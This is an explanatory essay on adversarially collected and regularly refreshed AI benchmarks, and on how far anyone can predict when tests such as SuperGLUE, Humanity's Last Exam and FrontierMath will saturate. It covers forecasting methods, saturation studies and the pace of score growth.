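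In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) automatically filtered test sets with 18 different models in turn. Filtering with a stronger model lowered the scores of the evaluated models more. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and a question-answering set, they again found that questions meant to fool a stronger model were harder for models in general, and hardest for the model they were meant to fool. So the difficulty is partly real and partly specific to one model, which makes these tests more useful for finding weaknesses than for ranking systems.

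Kiela and colleagues had anticipated this objection and recommended having workers try to fool a mixture of models, as the fourth inference round did. They also noted that scores on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. A mixture reduces dependence on any one model, but future models will still have an advantage if their mistakes differ from those of the whole mixture. Kiela and colleagues conceded that they could not account for models that did not exist yet.

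Bowman and Dahl preferred to improve ordinary fixed tests, with experts helping crowdworkers write more varied questions. They estimated that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They saw a place for adversarial methods in occasional competitions, where people would try to fool several systems to compare how hard each was to fool. These competitions would still measure error rates, as Dynabench does, without building a permanent test from one model's mistakes.

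### Do the same questions make good training data?

Dynamic benchmarking is also supposed to improve models, since each round's examples become training data for the next. Stronger models are then meant to lead people to write new kinds of test questions, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone worked from the same Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

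The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Adversarial training usually raised scores on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa gained about nine points on a test that other researchers had built to fool it. But adversarial training usually lowered scores on 12 question-answering sets from other sources. BERT scored significantly higher after ordinary training on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six of those. On biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 23.5 per cent after training on questions that had fooled it.

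The reason may be that the questions that fooled BERT covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary workers' questions started with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. The adversarial workers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this loss of coverage. Training on a random selection of the adversarial workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled the model, usually worked better than training only on those that had.

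Kaushik and colleagues tested a single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds of about a day each to test whether the method helps over more rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test set of about 1,000 examples on the same passages, without trying to fool any model.

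Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then its advantage disappeared. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data scored 84.4 per cent and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2 per cent. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much but were more varied, and their hypotheses alone contained fewer cues to the answer. They also helped a newer model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8 per cent when trained on them and 83.1 per cent when trained on ordinary data, so the benefit extended beyond the model that workers had tried to fool.

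This is the best reply to the critics, because the test was independent and not adversarial. But the test was narrow, covering the ten passages that the model had trained on, with about 700 training examples for each. All three kinds of training gave about the same results on MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether a model uses word order. Many rounds can teach a model a small domain thoroughly, but this experiment gives no sign that what the model learns carries over to other texts.

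### A proof that progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what the procedure can guarantee under ideal conditions. In their model, a population of questions $\mathcal{D}$ contains everything that matters, and a perfect classifier exists. Whatever data they receive, model builders can produce a model that is wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of it. Annotators can find all of a model's mistakes. If $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the starting data and $\overline{\mathcal{D}}_t$ the mistakes of the model from round $t$, the next round's data is an equal mixture of everything so far:

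$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1}=\frac{1}{t+2}\left(\mathcal{D}_0+\sum_{s=0}^{t}\overline{\mathcal{D}}_s\right).$$

The final classifier is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

Three rounds reduce the error from about $\epsilon$ to the order of $\epsilon^2$, provided the starting data resemble the whole population. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's mistakes. The second model's total error is at most $\epsilon$, so it can be wrong on at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of that half, and the two models can share mistakes on at most $2\epsilon^2$ of all questions. Similar reasoning limits the mistakes the third model shares to $3\epsilon^2$ with the first and $6\epsilon^2$ with the second, for a total of at most $11\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent, the vote is wrong on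 at most 0.11 per cent of questions.

More rounds do not improve the guarantee. For any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data or the votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the error stays at or above

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{8}.$$

The difficulty is that later models can forget earlier rounds and repeat old mistakes, because each earlier set of mistakes makes up a smaller share of the mixture as rounds accumulate. When the mixture has 11 equal parts, a model can fail on a fraction $11\epsilon$ of the examples in any one part and still keep its total error at $\epsilon$.

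The theorem describes a worst case, and its error floor is low, at about one error in 3,200 questions when $\epsilon$ is 5 per cent. To see whether models stall in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on the inference dataset SNLI. They kept only examples that a reference model had classified correctly, so that zero error was possible, then gave more weight to the examples each new model got wrong. The error of the majority vote stayed above zero however many rounds they ran. No people took part, so the simulation reweighted existing questions instead of adding new ones.

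Mislabelled questions make matters worse. A model can't learn to predict random labels, so these questions remain among its mistakes. If their share of the population is larger than $\epsilon$, they make up a substantial part of the later data. Careful checking helps. A linguist who examined 500 development examples from each round of Adversarial NLI found only 3 or 4 per cent ambiguous or debatable. But as models improve, a smaller share of bad labels is enough to cause trouble.

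A more complicated design does better. The organisers run three rounds, combine the resulting models by vote, collect the examples the combined model gets wrong, and start another three rounds. Doing this three times takes nine rounds and reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$. Shirali and colleagues doubt that going further would be practical.

The theorem is consistent with the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, whose model kept improving after round 3, because a model can improve even when improvement isn't guaranteed. The theorem also doesn't limit how long people can keep writing questions that models get wrong, since it concerns whether the rounds produce better models.

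### Cost and comparison over time

A renewed test costs more and makes results from different years harder to compare. Kiela and colleagues asked the creators of three inference datasets what they had paid per validated example, and the answers were about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. They argued that the higher price would be a bargain if the test lasted longer. At those prices, an adversarial test would have to stay useful more than about 1.5 times as long as one like MNLI to be better value. The price should also rise with each round, because stronger models are harder to fool. Workers on Adversarial NLI needed over three minutes per verified error in round 1 and nearly six in round 2.

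On the difficulty of comparing scores across rounds, Kiela and colleagues pointed to the yearly machine-translation contests, where researchers accept that scores from 2014 and 2016 are not comparable. They recommended testing each model on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, which would also show whether models forget what they learned earlier. Fixed tests are therefore still needed, since a changing test cannot provide a single long record of progress as GLUE did.

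### Tests that replace their questions on a schedule

Newer dynamic tests mostly replace questions because they are old, whether or not a model got them wrong. The main purpose is to prevent contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. According to a summary in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option from MMLU, a popular fixed exam, word for word 57 per cent of the time.

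*LiveBench* (2024) draws questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and also includes harder versions of questions from older tests. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so a program can mark it without human or model judges. The test originally covered six areas, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record results, reports that about a sixth of the questions change each month, so the whole test is replaced in roughly half a year.

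LiveBench doesn't use a particular model to select its questions, so it avoids the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found. But it also lacks the adversarial method's main strength, because its new questions are not necessarily harder. A model that can solve this month's competition problems can probably solve next month's, so the test can saturate unless its maintainers also raise the difficulty.

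New questions may also overlap with a model's training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on recently published text, warns that a recent publication date does not prove that a model has never seen the material, because a new page may repeat an old one. Its test needs no questions or labels because it measures how far a model can compress new text, which depends on how well the model predicts each word. *MMBench-Live* (2026) regularly renews tests that combine text and images, either of which can leak into training data.

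Other designs generate questions on demand. DyVal, from 2023, builds each problem from a graph of linked steps, so its users can make problems more complex as models improve. OKBench, from 2025, generates questions automatically from Wikipedia. But *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* points out that producing new questions does not guarantee that they cover the whole ability being tested. Bowman and Dahl had made the same complaint about adversarial collection.

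*Agent Island* (2026) replaces a fixed set of questions with multiplayer games between models. The opponents improve along with the field, so there is no maximum score to reach. However, a win shows only that one model beat others, not how well any of them would do at a particular task.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends regular updates, adversarial collection and hidden questions that rotate in and out of use. It also found that larger tests tended to be less saturated, and that the number of questions was among the strongest predictors of saturation. That supports Bowman and Dahl's simpler proposal to make fixed tests much bigger, though regularly updated tests could be made bigger too.

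## Can a benchmark's useful life be predicted?

A benchmark's useful life can be predicted only roughly. Someone who applied GLUE's rate of progress to SuperGLUE in July 2019 would have expected models to reach the human score 12 to 16 months after SuperGLUE's release; they actually took 20. That is a decent forecast, but the same method would have been wrong by years for some later tests. Large studies of benchmarks have found a few regularities, though none that would let a designer predict when a test will stop being useful.

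A benchmark's useful life is hard to predict partly because it is hard to decide when that life ends. SuperGLUE lasted 20 months if the end is when a model reached the human score, but only five months if it is when the best score came within a point of that, which T5 achieved in October 2019. The SuperGLUE forecasts below treat reaching the human score as the end.

### What GLUE's pace implied for SuperGLUE

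The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 88.4 in early July 2019, which is 18.4 points in about 15 months. At that pace, closing SuperGLUE's 18.3-point gap would take

$$T=\frac{18.3}{18.4/15}\approx 15 \text{ months}.$$

Counting from May 2019, that gives August 2020. The SuperGLUE paper's lower starting point for GLUE, 66.5, shortens the estimate to about a year.

A constant number of points per month is a crude assumption, because the last points before the ceiling are usually the hardest to gain. One common correction is to measure progress in log-odds. For a score of $s$ out of 100,

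$$\ell(s)=\ln\frac{s}{100-s}.$$

On this scale, going from 95 to 96 counts for nearly five times as much as going from 70 to 71. GLUE scores rose 1.18 units, or 0.079 a month. SuperGLUE's gap was 1.26 units, which at that rate gives a revised estimate of 16 months. The correction changes little because the two tests covered almost the same range of scores.

All three estimates were four to eight months too short. They were still more informative than "challenging to close", but there are good reasons not to trust the method much.

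The forecast relied on a single precedent and assumed that a point was as hard to gain on SuperGLUE as on GLUE. It was roughly right partly by luck, because models closed most of the gap within months and then slowed sharply.

### SQuAD as a second and third precedent

Another available precedent was SQuAD, a Stanford test in which systems answer questions about Wikipedia passages, though the length of its useful life depends on the metric. SQuAD came out in June 2016, and systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed its human score for exact matches in January 2018, after about 19 months. Models passed the human score on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, in the autumn of 2018, after about 27 months.

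SQuAD 2.0 followed in June 2018. It added questions that the passage does not answer, so systems also had to recognise when to give no answer. Models reached the human F1 score about nine months later, around March 2019.

By the time the designers revised the SuperGLUE paper in July 2019, three similar tests had lasted about 9, 14 and 27 months. SuperGLUE lasted 20 months, which is within that range. A designer could have used these durations to predict "probably one to two years", without any calculation from scores.

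However, the three cases are not fully independent. BERT came out in October 2018 and raised scores on both SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE within a few months, so the short useful lives of those two benchmarks mostly reflect one event. A forecast based on them assumes that another advance like BERT will come soon. RoBERTa and T5 did follow, but nobody could have predicted that from the earlier dates.

### Forecasting from smaller models

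Another approach is to look at how scores on one test change as models grow, without considering earlier tests. Finnveden (2020) tried this in an online post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, using OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it. SuperGLUE was one of his 11 categories of tasks.

He could not simply plot accuracy against size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was far more text than the small ones needed for their size. That made them look better next to the largest model than they would in an efficient comparison. Finnveden therefore worked in three steps:

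1. He rescaled each accuracy $a$ so that guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable score as 1:

$$\tilde a=\frac{a-a_{\text{guess}}}{a_{\text{max}}-a_{\text{guess}}}.$$

   Where a human score existed, he usually put the maximum about five points above it.

2. He plotted the rescaled accuracy against each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves.

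3. He used published scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of text, to work out how much computation a given loss would require. Training a model with $N$ parameters once through $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations.

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, which would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's computation, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and five to ten years of cheaper hardware might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

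These forecasts are about cost, so predicting a date also requires a forecast of how much companies will spend. The cost forecasts are also uncertain, because an S-shaped curve looks almost straight until it begins to flatten. Finnveden had no data from beyond that point, so he could not tell where the flattening would begin. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90 per cent and the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic.

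The larger problem with using Finnveden's forecast to predict the SuperGLUE leaderboard is that it covered few-shot results, whereas the leading systems were fine-tuned. A fine-tuned DeBERTa passed the human score with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Finnveden allowed for this possibility, writing that researchers who cared about these particular tests might find much better methods within a few years, and that a fine-tuned model reaching human scores would not impress him much.

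He also gave a plausible reason why people overestimate how long tests will last. We notice the reasoning we would use to answer a question and assume that no machine will succeed until it can reason the same way. Shortcuts in the data often make such reasoning unnecessary.

A similar post, *Predictions for GPT-N*, sorted the same tests by the shape of their curves, partly by eye. It lists SuperGLUE as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, but lists CB, ReCoRD and WiC, three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, as levelling off. The average cannot keep rising in a straight line to 100 if those three level off below it. The post also lists HellaSwag as levelling off, with no great gains from larger models. But in March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, about level with people and up from 79.3 for GPT-3.

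Finnveden (2023) has since checked his curves against GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and PaLM-2. Few benchmark designers have checked their expectations this way.

### Do benchmarks follow a common pattern?

If most benchmarks had similar score histories, a designer could at least tell how far along a new one was in its useful life. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked for such patterns in 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public collection of results. They grouped the curves of record scores by shape for 654 benchmarks that had at least five record scores spread over at least a year. A benchmark with several metrics could supply several curves.

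| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Little progress, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE contain examples of two of these shapes. GLUE's Winograd task jumped late, while SuperGLUE as a whole rose early and flattened. Ott and colleagues measure each new record $R_i$ as a share of the total rise from the first result $A$ to the best one $M$:

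$$r_i=\frac{R_i-R_{i-1}}{M-A}.$$

By October 2022 the top SuperGLUE score had risen 19.8 points above the designers' baseline. RoBERTa accounted for 66 per cent of that rise and T5 for another 22 per cent, both in 2019.

But $M$ is known only afterwards. In May 2019 nobody could tell which of the three shapes SuperGLUE would follow. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks "remains rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts". They found that large improvements in language processing clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, so both suites appeared when progress was faster than usual.

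A plateau is also hard to interpret, because the curve looks the same whether models have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest. Missing results could flatten curves too. The team checked a sample of papers and estimated that Papers With Code had captured only about a third of the record scores.

They thought suites of many tasks would be less likely to saturate quickly, and gave SuperGLUE as an example. That is an odd choice, since better pretraining had raised most of its task scores together.

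### What the 2026 saturation study can and cannot predict

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* comes closer to answering the question, because its 23 annotators recorded the age and design of 60 language benchmarks along with the best models' scores. Its definition of saturation doesn't use human scores, so a benchmark can remain unsaturated after models pass the human score, as long as those models' scores still differ.

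The study measures saturation with an index between 0 and 1. Take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, as fractions, on a test with $n$ questions. The index is

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}.$$

SE is the expected size of chance differences between the two scores. The usual statistical choice would be $\alpha=1$, but the researchers chose 0.5 because otherwise a few very large tests would hardly ever count as saturated.

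By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5 per cent among benchmarks over 60 months old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors when the researchers combined all the factors.

These totals depend heavily on the choice of $\alpha$. If a test has 1,000 questions and its five leading models score between 88 and 91 per cent, the index is 0.86 with $\alpha=0.5$, which counts as high saturation, but 0.008 with $\alpha=1$, which counts as very low. When the researchers switched to $\alpha=1$, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, so the comparisons between tests are more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60.

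Two further features of the index limit what the study can show about useful life. The formula includes the number of questions, so bigger tests get lower values almost automatically. The index also measures only how close the leading models' scores are to each other. If all five scored about 20 per cent, the test would count as highly saturated even though no model had come near to solving it. The researchers call that stagnation and acknowledge that the available data often cannot distinguish it from true saturation.

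The findings about design are more useful to someone planning a test, mostly because they are negative. Keeping test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result fits GLUE and SuperGLUE, which saturated despite their hidden labels. Asking models to write answers rather than choose them made no difference either. Tests in several languages were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

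Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of the same age. The study lists BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among those that had long remained unsaturated. This is now out of date for ARC-AGI, since the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles.

A designer could still take a rough base rate from the study. If about four in ten widely used tests less than two years old are already saturated, the chance that a new one will be saturated within two years is higher than four in ten, since many of those tests had not yet reached that age. The study offers no way to convert these odds into a number of months for a particular test.

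### Are the famous cases typical?

GLUE and SuperGLUE are well known partly because models used up their headroom so quickly, and a list of such cases makes every benchmark look short-lived. The two studies suggest that most benchmarks last longer than the famous ones. Ott and colleagues found that steady growth in performance was the most common pattern, and nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* were not highly saturated.

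These samples have their own biases. The sample drawn from developers' reports includes only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, and companies have little reason to keep reporting a test that no longer separates their models. Old tests that saturated early may therefore be missing, which would make age look less harmful than it is. Ott and colleagues excluded curves that covered less than a year, which removed some tests that models solved immediately and many that nobody used.

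Many benchmarks get little use. Only half of the 1,318 language benchmarks in their data had results from three or more different dates. A designer who predicts a short useful life for a benchmark is assuming that people will use it.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* finds that neither citations nor appearances in company reports significantly predict saturation after adjusting for a benchmark's age. This gives little reason to prefer other prominent tests as the comparison for a prominent one. All 60 benchmarks in the study were fairly popular, however, so it cannot show how they compare with obscure ones.

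### What later designers expected

The papers introducing two large successors described difficulty much as GLUE's had. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, appeared in September 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent. Its paper said, correctly, that the best models needed substantial improvement in every subject before they reached expert accuracy, but gave no date. Google claimed 90.0 per cent for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, slightly above the paper's estimate for experts.

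BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. Its June 2022 paper repeated GLUE's claim almost word for word, describing the tasks as believed to be beyond the capabilities of current language models. Two months earlier, Google had announced that PaLM outperformed the average human rater on the tasks it was tested on. The claim was therefore already out of date for the collection as a whole, although many individual tasks remained hard.

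Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did something new in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) by naming a score and a date. Their test has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. They wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025", because models had gone from near zero to near perfect on earlier benchmarks in a short time.

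The scores rose quickly from a very low start:

- At launch in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 per cent. Its o3-mini scored 13.4 on the questions without images.
- In late June 2025 every reported score was still below 30 per cent, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.
- At the end of January 2026 the best result published by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the test, was 38.3 per cent, for Gemini 3 Pro. The figure comes from 전 (2026), in *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo.
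- On February 12, 2026 the record was 48.4 per cent, for Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

By these figures, the forecast was slightly too early. It may have come true on a looser reading, because xAI claimed in July 2025 that Grok 4 Heavy had passed 50 per cent on the text-only questions with the help of tools. Either way, it was much closer than a forecast based on GLUE's pace would have been. At GLUE's rate of improvement in log-odds, going from 8 to 50 per cent takes 31 months, which would have put the result in August 2027.

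| Test | Published | Best score at launch | What the designers wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | beyond current models and methods | human score (87.1) passed after 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | gap "challenging to close" | human score (89.8) passed after 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | about 44 | substantial improvement needed to match experts | 90.0 after 39 months |
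| BIG-bench | June 2022 | varied by task | believed to be beyond current models | average human rater already passed on many tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0 | over 50 plausible by the end of 2025 | 38.3 to 48.4 in early 2026 |

One close forecast is weak evidence that designers can predict a benchmark's useful life. Calling an outcome "plausible" is also safe, since a plausible event may not happen. But this is the only statement in the table that readers could compare with a result. It also shows that the designers had learned the lesson of earlier tests. If anything, they expected progress to be faster than it was.

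Phan and colleagues also expected the test to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, which has held up less well. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30 per cent of the test's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and in September 2026 the test's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2 per cent on the subset that autumn, but this score is not comparable with the earlier ones because removing faulty questions changes the test.

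By late October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, listed the original exam among 14 "legacy" evaluations and HLE-Diamond among the nine in its current index. Several others in the index are also newer or harder versions of retired tests.

### More headroom has not bought much more time

The clearest change since 2019 is that designers release benchmarks on which models start much further below human performance. Models started 18 points below people on SuperGLUE and about 82 points below experts on Humanity's Last Exam. Those experts score around 90 per cent in their own fields, according to Live Science. Although Humanity's Last Exam started with four and a half times as much headroom, Artificial Analysis had moved the original test to its legacy list within 21 months, about as long as SuperGLUE lasted.

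Some of that headroom came from how the organisers selected questions. They let contributors submit a question only if leading models had failed on it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter after more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers chose from those. The low launch scores were therefore "partially by design", as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. SuperGLUE's designers had filtered whole tasks in a similar way.

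FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the group Epoch AI, is the most extreme case. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent on the original 50 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The second score is for a corrected set of 43 problems. Removing errors could explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain most of it, because the new set still contained hard problems that no model had solved until then.

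The table compares how fast the leading score rose on five tests. The rates are calculated from the scores given above.

| Test | Rise in the best score | Months | Points a month | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 70.0 to 88.4 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 to 89.9 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| MMLU | 43.9 to 90.0 | 39 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0 to 38.3 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
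| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5 to 97.6 | 14 | 6.6 | 0.47 |

The first three rates are similar, so GLUE's rate predicted SuperGLUE's useful life tolerably well and would have done the same for MMLU. For FrontierMath Tier 4, it would have predicted seven years, but the test lasted 14 months.

Faster progress in 2025 and 2026 probably explains part of the difference. The spread of difficulty within a test matters too. Scores climb gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard questions, but if the questions are all about equally hard, scores stay near zero until models reach that level and then rise quickly. Filtering out everything that current models can solve lowers the first score but doesn't necessarily add questions that will stay unsolved for long. To predict a test's life, a designer needs to know how hard its hardest questions are, and a launch score near zero gives almost no information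 about that.

Stricter scoring can also create headroom, without making the questions harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and groups them into families of four variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, so by the usual measure the test was already saturated when it appeared. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related variants.

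The stricter score is lower because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 89 per cent of the time. Halving its error rate would raise that to 94 per cent. Such scoring gives a designer some control over a test's headroom, but predicting how long the test will last still requires knowing how quickly models will become more reliable.
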